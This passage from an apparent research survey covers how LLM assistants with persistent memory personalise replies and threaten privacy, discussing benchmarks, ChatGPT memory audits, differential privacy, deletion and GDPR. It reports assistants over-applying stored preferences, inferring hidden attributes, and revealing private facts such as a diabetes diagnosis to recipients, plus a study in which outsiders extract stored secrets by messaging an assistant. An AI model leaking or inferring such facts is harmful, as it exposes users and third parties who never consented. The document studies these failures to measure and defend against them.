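Better retrieval and stronger instructions to personalise can produce the opposite error. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes memories that a reply should ignore, those that may support it and those that must dominate it. A user's taste for Sichuan food is irrelevant to a question about the weather and may help with a dinner order, but if the user is vegetarian, the order must be vegetarian.

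*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) measured how well eight recent models make such distinctions. Each of its 1,227 pairs keeps the same stored preference and request but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two replies. When the models wrote their own replies, they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of pairs and got both replies right in only 3.6% to 18.3%.

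| Model | Used the preference in both situations | Both replies right | Both right when choosing from four replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.0% | 17.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.1% | 18.3% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 88.7% | 9.3% | 66.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 92.0% | 3.6% | 23.6% |

Most of the models could often recognise a suitable reply, so they seem to use whatever preference is present out of habit when they write their own. A stricter instruction reduced how often Astra used the preference in both situations to 54.0% and raised its success rate to 26.8%. Filtering memories by topic would hardly help, since the preference passed a relevance check for both situations in 98.6% of pairs.

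These rates don't show how often the error occurs in ordinary use, because every pair contains a situation in which the preference should give way. Some of the labels are also debatable. In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has just enough credit for coffee from an urn. Claude Opus 5 recommended skipping the urn and visiting another shop later, which the judge marked as wrong, but a user who really drinks nothing else might agree with Claude. Lu and colleagues also excluded replies that offered one option in case the preference applied and another in case it didn't, though this can be a sensible answer when an assistant is unsure.

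An assistant with stored memory can also apply a preference to the wrong part of a user's life. For preferences that differed between work and personal life, Li, Chen and colleagues found that the assistant with the file of notes applied one context's preference to the other in 26.9% of cases. It got both contexts right in 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for an assistant with no memory. For one user, the file kept a wish to deal with tasks one at a time but left out that this applied only to personal matters.

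Sometimes a stored fact is irrelevant to the request. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a user's request for documentaries in which a word with two meanings linked the request to the user's fear of deep water. The models warned about the fear instead of recommending films. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that add the user's job or mood to a standard definition, or turn a neutral question into a plan for the user's life. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also tests whether models tiresomely repeat a preference that was relevant the first few times.

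*OP-Bench* (2026) suggests two causes. Memory systems retrieve something even when nothing stored is relevant, and models then give more attention to the retrieved text than to the user's question, after a correction for length. Attention here is a quantity inside the network, and a high value doesn't prove that the retrieved text changed the reply.

### From benchmarks to real users

Most of these benchmarks use simulated users because researchers know their preferences exactly. Simulated users also make the assistant's task easier in some ways. Li and colleagues' four users, based on television characters, nearly always reveal their preferences when they react to the assistant. Two annotators confirmed this for 99.3% of a sample of sessions. Many real users would put up with an unwanted reminder without saying so. An assistant that can't learn from clear reactions will probably do no better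 with silence, so these tests are more convincing when models fail than when they succeed.

Real users can also be easier to serve than users invented to differ from one another. The flight choices in the study by Qiu and colleagues showed that real users have more in common. A model that ignores the user's history may therefore satisfy more real people than its benchmark score suggests.

*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) evaluates methods against text that real users wrote. Methods whose reward models differed by 20 percentage points in accuracy produced almost equally good text. For language models with at least 3 billion parameters, putting examples in the prompt beat every method guided by a reward model. This result is compatible with the ICML result, because copying features of a user's writing may be easier than inferring from feedback which of several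 replies the user would prefer.

The most direct test of memory with real people is the trial by Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They randomly assigned participants to a chatbot without memory, one that received summaries of earlier sessions, or one that received a summary of a survey about the participant. The analysis covers 992 people who discussed relationships with the chatbot on five consecutive days. Participants rated the chatbot with memory as more personalised than the one without, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. But they didn't find it significantly more useful, competent or appropriate, and ratings of usefulness rose over the five days at about the same rate in all three groups.

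The researchers planned the sample to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a small benefit. Four earlier conversations on assigned topics may also contain little that helps with the fifth. The trial didn't measure whether the summaries described the participants' preferences correctly. Each participant also saw only one chatbot, so nobody could compare a reply that used the memory with the reply they would have received without it.

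## What persistent memory reveals about the user

A memory that helps an assistant choose the right reply can also reveal things the user never meant to disclose. Suppose an assistant learns that a user comparing two jobs cares more about health insurance than about salary. The user has said nothing about their health, but people with a chronic illness are more likely to have this priority, so the assistant now has some evidence that the user is ill. The argument has three premises:

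1. The history h changes the probability that the user holds a certain value, v.
2. In the population, v is correlated with a private fact, s.
3. The history bears on s only through v.

It follows that the history also changes the probability of s, by exactly

P(s | h) − P(s) = [P(s | v) − P(s | not v)] × [P(v | h) − P(v)]

Suppose 20% of users put health insurance first, and 50% of those users have a chronic illness, compared with 10% of other users. Overall, 18% of users have a chronic illness. If a user's history raises the probability that they put health insurance first from 20% to 90%, the probability that they have a chronic illness rises by 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, from 18% to 46%.

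The second bracket measures what the assistant has learned about the user's values, so it can't shrink unless the assistant learns less. The first bracket limits the damage, because even an assistant that was certain of the priority could give illness a probability of only 50%. Premise 3 is a simplification, because real histories usually contain direct evidence too, such as a question about a drug. A rule against storing health information removes that direct evidence but leaves the correlation.

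### Many weak clues

One clue may reveal little, but a long history contains many. Suppose 1% of users have some condition, and each clue is 1.5 times as likely to appear in the history of a user who has it as in the history of one who doesn't. If the clues are independent given whether the user has the condition, each one the assistant sees multiplies the odds that the user has it by 1.5.

| Clues | Probability of the condition |
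|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 20 | 97% |

Each clue is weak evidence on its own, but ten together multiply the odds that the user has a particular hidden feature by about 58. A user who considers each message separately will see no reason to withhold any of them.

The same calculation can produce false suspicions if the clues share a cause, such as one evening spent helping a sick friend, or if it leaves out the topics the user never raised. Suppose there are 40 relevant topics, and users with the condition have a 30% chance of raising each one, while other users have a 20% chance. Each topic the user doesn't raise then multiplies the odds by 0.875. If a user raises ten topics and not the other 30, the probability that they have the condition ends up almost exactly at the original 1%. But a memory usually records only what the user said, so anyone who counts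 only the ten recorded topics will estimate 37%.

### Four kinds of harm

Consider a user who is trying to have a baby and has told nobody. A memory system can harm this user in four ways:

- *Inference.* The system works out the user's plans from questions about diet and sleep. The user loses control of the fact even if no other person learns it.
- *Disclosure to a third party.* The assistant writes to the user's manager about a business trip and includes a detail that gives the plans away.
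- *Use for another purpose.* The provider uses what it learned while helping with meals to choose advertisements.
- *Exposure.* An intruder obtains the stored data, or a relative who shares the user's tablet opens the app and reads it.

Memory makes users more exposed because a short list of facts is much easier to read than years of chats. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) shows that people who can only send messages to an assistant can sometimes extract stored secrets from it. In the paper's tests, deleting an original record but keeping its summary left the secret recoverable about 20% of the time, roughly the same as deleting nothing.

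### What audits found in ChatGPT's memory

Dash and colleagues examined 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries from 65 of 80 regular users, who had obtained their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated it. To identify entries that users had requested, the researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory". They detected no request for 96% of the entries, but users may have asked for some of these in other words.

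GPT-4o labelled 28% of entries as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing special-category data, such as health or religion. But 54% of participants had at least one entry with special-category data, and 35% had one about health. GPT-4o also labelled 52% of entries as describing the user's mental states, most often a desire.

These labels are rough. Two of the researchers checked 100 entries, and GPT-4o agreed with them on the two legal categories 74% of the time on average. If 28% of entries really contain personal data, a labeller that never marked an entry as personal data would be right about that category 72% of the time.

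Most entries in ChatGPT's saved list repeated what the user had said. GPT-4o judged 77% to be direct statements or paraphrases, 14% to be logical inferences, and the rest to have weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user likes Nirvana. Much of the risk of inference comes from what a reader could conclude by combining entries.

Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* reports a larger audit of 12,112 memory entries from 766 users. GPT-5 labelled the entries, and Garimella describes the results as a first pass that may not be fully correct. About 65% of entries contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. Eighty-four entries, from 46 users, dealt with highly sensitive matters such as addiction, immigration status or domestic violence.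 Some entries listed drugs with their doses, and one contained the username and password for a student's database.

Ordinary memory entries can also identify a person when someone combines them. Garimella gives the example of a user who lives in Berlin, works as a senior data engineer at SAP, and has a pregnant wife called Maria. If three facts are independent and each fits one person in a hundred, only one person in a million fits all three. Among the 577 users with at least three entries, GPT-5 rated 83% at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3% at high risk. These ratings are the model's estimates and don't come from attempts to find anyone.

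The audit also found identifying information about other people in 5.8% of entries. These entries came from more than a quarter of users and included children's names, a spouse's employer and an ex-partner's behaviour.

Both audits cover ChatGPT's list of saved entries, which is no longer the main basis of its memory, so the shares could be different now.

### Inferring attributes from conversations

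Researchers were inferring private facts from everyday data long before chatbots had memory. Kosinski and colleagues showed in 2013 that Facebook likes predict private attributes. In 2023, Staab and colleagues showed that language models can infer attributes such as age, location and income from text that never states them. They also studied chatbots that steer a conversation to draw out such facts.

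In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested whether an ordinary assistant leads users to reveal more even when it isn't designed to. Claude Sonnet 5 played 300 users who asked for help in 80 sessions. Each user had 24 attributes copied from one respondent to a US census survey. The system wrote a summary after every session. In one condition the assistant read the earlier summaries before replying, and in the other it didn't. A model then guessed the attributes from all the summaries. For all four assistants tested, the summaries eventually revealed more about users whose assistant had read them, and the gap generally grew with further sessions.

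The difference came from the assistant's replies. Users stated or confirmed an attribute about equally often with and without memory in the first message of a session, but in later messages they did so 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without. For example, a user might mention changing shifts. In a later session the assistant assumes that the user works shifts, the user confirms this and adds a detail, and the next summary records both. When the researchers removed all the assistant's mentions of certain attributes for ten sessions, the number of these attributes that the model newly inferred fell from 96 to 58 per thousand.

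Refusing to discuss an attribute can also reveal it. In a version where users tried not to state any attribute, those without health insurance declined to discuss insurance 14 percentage points more often than those with it. A refusal was therefore evidence that a user was uninsured, and the model's next guess shifted in that direction. This made the model right more often about uninsured users and wrong more often about insured ones.

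Real people may confirm or correct an assistant's assumptions less often than simulated users do. But in a pilot with eight human participants, the model inferred more new attributes about every participant with memory on than with it off. If memory made no difference, the chance of this happening for all eight would be about 1 in 256.

### Telling the wrong person

An assistant that writes messages for its user has to decide what each recipient should know. Researchers often judge these decisions by *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that sharing information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting. For example, it is appropriate to share a patient's diagnosis with a doctor but usually not with a landlord.

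*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models the memories of ten invented people, averaging 147 attributes each, and asked for messages to recipients such as employers and landlords. It generated five replies per task and counted a violation if any reply revealed an attribute to someone who shouldn't have it. Violation rates ranged from 14.8% of attributes for GPT-4o to 69.1% for Qwen-3 32B. GPT-4o did best partly because it shared less information overall, including only 44% of the facts that recipients needed, compared with 57% for GPT-5.

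The risk also grows with use. With one reply per task, GPT-5 had wrongly revealed 0.1% of attributes after one task and 9.6% after 40. This measure is cumulative, so it can't fall, but it is the right one for secrets because the recipient can't unlearn them. An assistant that wrongly shares a given fact in 1% of tasks has a 33% chance of wrongly sharing it at least once in 40 tasks.

These models are now old, and the labels for which facts were inappropriate to share came from GPT-5. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and also covers replies that never name the private fact. In one example, an assistant booking a hotel for a user with diabetes asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, from which the person arranging the trip can guess that the user has diabetes.

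The researchers combined ten invented people with ten private attributes and ten routine tasks that didn't require the assistant to use the attribute. Another model read only the reply and guessed what was private about the sender. The table shows how often at least one of five replies named the attribute, and how often at least one led to a correct first guess. The second figure excludes correct guesses that the model also made when the memory contained nothing about the attribute.

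| Model | Named it | Led to a correct guess | Named it, with a privacy instruction | Led to a correct guess, with a privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

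A privacy instruction nearly stopped three of the models from naming the attribute, but the attribute could still be guessed correctly from their replies in 13% to 21% of cases. Removing its name from the stored records hardly lowered this rate, which went from 21.0% to 20.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol with the privacy instruction. As expected from the correlation argument, the model could still make requests that suggest diabetes without the word "diabetes" in those records.

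The test probably overstates what most recipients would notice, since the guessing model had instructions to look for private attributes and a hotel clerk is usually busy with other work. Users may also want the assistant to make some of the revealing requests. A user with diabetes might well want the refrigerator, although the assistant could ask for it without mentioning medicine.

An assistant can also reveal something that the user never said in any one session. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote 288 synthetic cases of this in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*. In one case, the assistant can learn from one session that a scheme is for repaying overdue rent, and from other sessions that the user's next payment is linked to that scheme. The user then asks for a message about changing the payment date, and the message doesn't need to mention the debt. In 22.9% of cases,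 a small Qwen model given the full history stated the complete secret in at least two of three attempts. The rate ranged from 5.9% to 13.9% across six memory systems.

Some of this improvement came from the memory losing details, which also makes it less useful to the assistant. With LangMem, the system with the lowest rate, the model received all the facts that make up the secret in only 60% of trials.

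### Do users accept the exchange?

Many users may consider all this a fair exchange for better help, but it is uncertain whether memory improves the help they get. Kaneko and colleagues' simulated assistants gave more helpful and coherent replies with memory, but the Google DeepMind trial with real participants found no significant gain in usefulness.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chats. Each participant rated about twelve inferences, half chosen by the participant and half chosen by the system as especially sensitive. Participants considered 77% of the 215 inferences accurate and reported more interest than distress. Their average comfort was 4.0 on a five-point scale.

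Even so, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, for inferences that were both intrusive and surprising. One participant hadn't expected that the system could infer she might be socially isolated. Participants also thought 23 of the 166 accurate inferences were not useful for the system to have. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

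Users' comfort with an inference depended heavily on who would use it. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI platform, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. People who accept an assistant's use of inferences about them may therefore not accept their use in advertising, which OpenAI has begun to base on the context of conversations.

Eighteen people are too few to represent users in general, and people willing to load their chat history into a research tool are probably less worried about privacy than most. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) describes a larger study by Tran and colleagues, which asked 300 ChatGPT users to judge invented scenarios. Safeguards such as anonymisation affected their judgments more than the recipient's trustworthiness did, which also suggests that people's acceptance is conditional.

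Acceptance is harder to infer from behaviour. Most of the donors in both audits had stored memories, so they had used ChatGPT with memory on. Users may leave the memory setting alone because they are happy with the exchange or because they have never heard of the setting.

A user's consent also doesn't cover everyone the memory affects. The children, colleagues and former partners in Garimella's sample never consented, and neither did many of the people about whom a system draws inferences. The user who cared about health insurance disclosed no illness, and the 46% estimate depends on what other people revealed about themselves.

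## Protecting the user, and what protection costs in accuracy

A safeguard can limit what outsiders, the provider or the assistant learn about a user. Encrypting the stored memory keeps a thief from reading it and doesn't affect the replies, because the assistant can still read all of the memory. But if a safeguard keeps the assistant from learning a user's type, the assistant can't choose replies to suit that type.

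### A limit on inference

*Differential privacy* puts a number on such a limit. Let M be a procedure that turns information about the user into an output, with some randomness. Applied to the user's type, M is differentially private with budget ε if, for any two types z₁ and z₂ and any set S of outputs,

P(output in S | z₁) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S | z₂)

Under differential privacy with a budget of ε, the likelihood ratio of any output is at most e^ε, so seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds by no more than that. A budget of 1 allows a factor of about 2.7. A 50% suspicion that a user has an illness can then rise to 73% at most, and a 1% suspicion to 2.7%. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) proves that this limit on probabilities is equivalent to differential privacy in the usual setting, where someone tries to find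 out whether a person's record is in a database.

A simple procedure reaches the limit exactly. With 73% probability, the user's device truthfully reports whether the user wants verdicts, and otherwise it reports the opposite. In the job-offer case with even odds, an assistant that has only this report can expect a utility of 0.73, compared with 1 with the true answer and 0.6 with no information.

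Differential privacy also keeps the total variation distance between two types at or below (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1). Putting this into the earlier lower bound gives

worst-case regret ≥ D / (e^ε + 1)

With D = 0.8 and a budget of 1, the floor is 0.22, however many conversations went into the output. Without the limit, it fell below 0.0001 after 100 messages in the earlier example.

### Noise before storage or on release

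If the device adds the noise before anything leaves it, the provider and the assistant have only the noisy version, so the same bound applies to both. *Profile-DP* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to user profiles. The user marks each fact as shared or withheld. The system passes on the shared facts, replaces many of the withheld ones with a broad category, such as "managers" for an occupation, and omits the rest. It picks each category at random but favours those close to the truth.

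In tests on 500 requests, the fuller of the two methods kept 89% of the shared facts, and its released profiles disclosed at most 35% of the withheld ones. Methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% of the shared facts when they disclosed 35% or less of the withheld ones.

The formal bound limits only what the release reveals beyond the shared facts, but a shared occupation can itself reveal a withheld work history. The fuller method therefore obscures some shared facts too, so it keeps fewer of them than the simpler method, which keeps 98%. The tests used budgets from 2 to 8,192. A budget of 64 allows the odds to change by up to a factor of e⁶⁴, which is too large to guarantee any privacy in practice, so at that level the evidence of privacy comes from the measured disclosure rather than the theorem.

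The alternative is to store the true memory and add noise only when sharing information from it. In *DP-MemView*, Kim, Min and colleagues (2026) consider a meal-planning app that could work out that a user has diabetes from the assistant's answers to ordinary questions. In their system, a trusted component reads the true memory and picks an instruction, partly at random, from a fixed public list. One instruction is to give advice that takes blood sugar into account. The model that writes to the app receives only the chosen instruction. The privacy bound applies to the app and to that model, but not to the trusted component, so an assistant could still use the full memory when it talks to the user alone.

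When the model had read the raw memory, a classifier could tell users with a private attribute from users without it after 16 questions, scoring 0.84 to 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. With the noisy instructions, the classifier scored 0.46 to 0.54. A version of the system without the noise always picked the best instruction. For one small model, removing the noise raised the score for personalisation that fitted the user's memory from 0.51 to 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1, and lowered the score for personalisation that the memory didn't support from 0.12 to 0.05. The noise therefore made the model miss some users' needs and treat other users as if they had conditions they didn't have. But without it, the classifier's score rose to 0.75.

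Adding noise to the replies themselves permanently reduces their accuracy. *Differentially Private Contextual Linear Bandits* (Shariff and Sheffet, 2018) studies a system that repeatedly chooses an action based on private information. If the action must be differentially private, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. *Randomized algorithms for precise measurement of differentially-private, personalized recommendations* (2023) explains that this is because every action always keeps a minimum probability, even after the system has identified it as bad. If an assistant can give only a verdict or the considerations, a privacy budget of 1 means that at least one type of user gets the wrong reply at least 27% of the time.

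Shariff and Sheffet avoid this with *joint* differential privacy, which lets each user's reply depend freely on that user's data and limits only what other users can learn about that data. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Joint privacy protects users from one another but not from a provider that sees every reply.

### How budgets add up

Each new noisy report adds to the budget, but reusing an earlier one doesn't. The table starts from even odds and shows what happens if the device makes a new report in every session.

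| Sessions | Highest probability with a budget of 1 per session | Budget per session if the total is 1 | Highest probability from one such session |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% | 0.5 | 62% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.2 | 55% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 0.1 | 52% |

No history can move the odds on a user's type from even to 99 to 1 unless the total privacy budget is at least ln 99, or about 4.6. If the total has no cap, the guarantee eventually rules out almost nothing. A provider can't promise both long-run identification and a small lifetime budget for the same feature.

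Kim and colleagues enforce the cap by keeping a running total for each private attribute. In one version of their main test, the budget of 2 allowed three selections, after which the app got generic advice on the subject.

A privacy budget for each message offers much less protection than the same budget for the user's type. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* that if a fact affects k records, the general bound for that fact is k times the budget for one record. With a budget of 0.1 per message, the bound for a fact that affects 100 messages is 10.

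Choosing the size of the budget is a matter of judgment. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) suggests that an agency publishing statistics might not want an adversary's odds to rise from even to more than two or three to one. For a user's type, that limit would mean a total budget of about 0.7 to 1.1, far below 4.6.

The conflict is milder if the budget protects only certain private facts. In the earlier health-insurance example, a budget of 1 for chronic illness lets its probability rise from 18% to 37%. The assistant can then become up to 68% sure that the user puts health insurance first. The budget doesn't restrict what the assistant learns about whether the user wants a verdict if that preference is unrelated to illness.

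### Practical safeguards

Most everyday safeguards come without a mathematical bound, but we can still ask whose knowledge they limit.

| Safeguard | Whose knowledge it limits | What the assistant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Session without memory | The assistant's | Everything it could have learned from the history |
| Notes the user can edit | Nobody's, until the user removes something | Whatever the user removes |
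| Storage on the device | The provider's, except for what each request contains | Often the help of a larger remote model |
| Separate memories | The assistant's, in each setting | Evidence from other settings |
| Storing only what decisions need | That of anyone who reads the memory later | Evidence for decisions nobody foresaw |

In a session without memory, the single-shot bound applies again, and the provider still receives the messages. With separate memories, the assistant may have to learn the same trait twice. At the earlier rates of 80% and 40%, learning it takes about 14 informative exchanges in each setting. But if the user wants different things at work and at home, separate memories lose little accuracy and prevent the assistant from mixing up the two. Ireri favours project-specific memory because people also let different acquaintances know different things about them.

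Storing data on the user's device protects the user only if the data is also processed there. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) notes that most memory systems send the user's context to remote models, which summarise and filter it. Lin and colleagues describe a smart-home assistant that keeps the profile in the home and sends a request to the cloud only after obscuring it and getting the user's approval.

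Another approach hides sensitive details behind placeholders. *MemPrivacy* (2026) sends the cloud typed placeholders, restores the real values on the device, and reports a negligible loss of usefulness. Lin and colleagues report a much larger loss in the earlier test of secrets spread across several sessions. Masking the values in the retrieved text cut disclosure from 13.9% to zero, but task completion fell from 20.2% to 5.2%. Removing only the clues that linked the records cut disclosure to 5.6% and left completion at 19.2%. This suggests that removing the links between facts can reduce usefulness less than hiding the facts themselves.

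Storing less can also protect the user with little loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues found that keeping only key personal facts, instead of all the user's messages, cut successful extraction of secrets by about 60% and lowered recall of useful facts by about five percentage points. However, the secrets were random codes, which a summary can drop without harm. A summary of key personal facts might well include a user's illness.

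### Deletion and unlearning

In the example of the two flats, if the memory stores only the updated probability of 67%, that estimate remains after the user deletes the message that led to it. To undo the inference, the system would need a record that this message had multiplied the odds by six.

For written summaries, the remedy is to remove the secret from every copy. When Chen and colleagues deleted the original and also rewrote, removed or redacted the summary, recovery of the secret fell to zero. They tested this on 50 cases, again using random codes, which a program can find by exact search. Finding every sentence that paraphrases or implies an illness is harder.

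Later messages can also preserve information that a user tries to delete. In the earlier example of the shift worker, the user's confirmation remains after the user deletes the first mention. Even after a perfect deletion, the system can draw the same conclusion again from other evidence, such as questions about sleeping during the day.

If the information is in a model's weights, removing it requires *machine unlearning*, which tries to produce the model that training would have produced without the data. Retraining from scratch does this directly but takes a lot of compute. Lin and colleagues review faster methods, some of which offer a guarantee similar to differential privacy. One such guarantee requires a strongly convex training objective, which has a single best solution, so it doesn't apply to large neural networks. It also covers only the model after removal, so someone who queried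 the earlier version may be able to compare the two and work out what changed.

Other methods train the model to give uninformative answers about the deleted subject, or add an instruction not to use a fact. Tests can show that the replies have changed, but not that every trace of the information is gone. A stricter test compares the system with one that never received the fact.

### European law

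The main European rules are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018 and which the European Commission proposed amending in November 2025. Article 4 defines *profiling* as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, including health, interests, personal preferences and behaviour. Inferring a user's type from their conversations fits this definition. Article 21 lets people object to profiling in some circumstances, and always when it is for direct marketing. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but an assistant that gives advice usually leaves the decision to the user.

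Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data on health, religion, sexual orientation and other sensitive matters unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In August 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a Lithuanian law under which authorities published declarations of interests online (C-184/20). It held that publishing the name of a declarant's partner can count as processing sensitive data, because readers can deduce the declarant's sexual orientation from it. In October 2024, it held that customers' online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even if the medicines are only probably for the customer (C-21/23).

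By this reasoning, a memory entry about health insurance could count as health data if it lets someone deduce an illness. The two rulings set no numerical threshold, so it is unclear whether a 46% probability would be enough.

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people the right to have their personal data erased in certain cases, for example when they withdraw consent and the provider has no other legal ground for keeping the data. An inference about an identifiable user is personal data, so the right can cover the inference as well as the messages behind it. The article doesn't specify how to remove an inference from a summary or a model. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Fine-tuning a model on a user's conversations therefore doesn't by itself take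 the data outside the GDPR.

### Memory that users carry between providers

Article 20 of the GDPR lets users move the data they have given one service to another if the processing is automated and relies on consent or a contract. EU regulators' 2017 guidelines count data observed from a person's activity as data the person provided, but not what a provider infers from it. A user can therefore move their chats to a new assistant, but has no right under this article to move the old assistant's estimate of what they want, so the new provider would have to infer it again.

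Stanford HAI's report from a March 2026 workshop proposes a memory that the user controls and many assistants can consult. A control layer would check each request, release only what the task needs, and log who read what. In one example, a pupil who changes maths apps gives the new one only her maths results and learning preferences. This would limit what each provider knows about the user while still giving the assistant the information it needs, provided the control layer can correctly identify that information.

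The report identifies serious obstacles to a shared memory. Earlier personal data stores attracted few users, partly because people had to host them themselves. The companies best placed to build the memory also benefit from keeping users' information where it is. If a few AI companies end up running it, switching could become harder, and an error could spread to every service that reads it. The report therefore recommends that the memory keep inferences separate from what the user has declared and let the user correct them.

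Revoking access stops a provider from reading the memory again, but the provider may still have copies or inferences from earlier requests. Narrow permissions don't fully solve this, because several small releases to the same provider can add up to a detailed profile.
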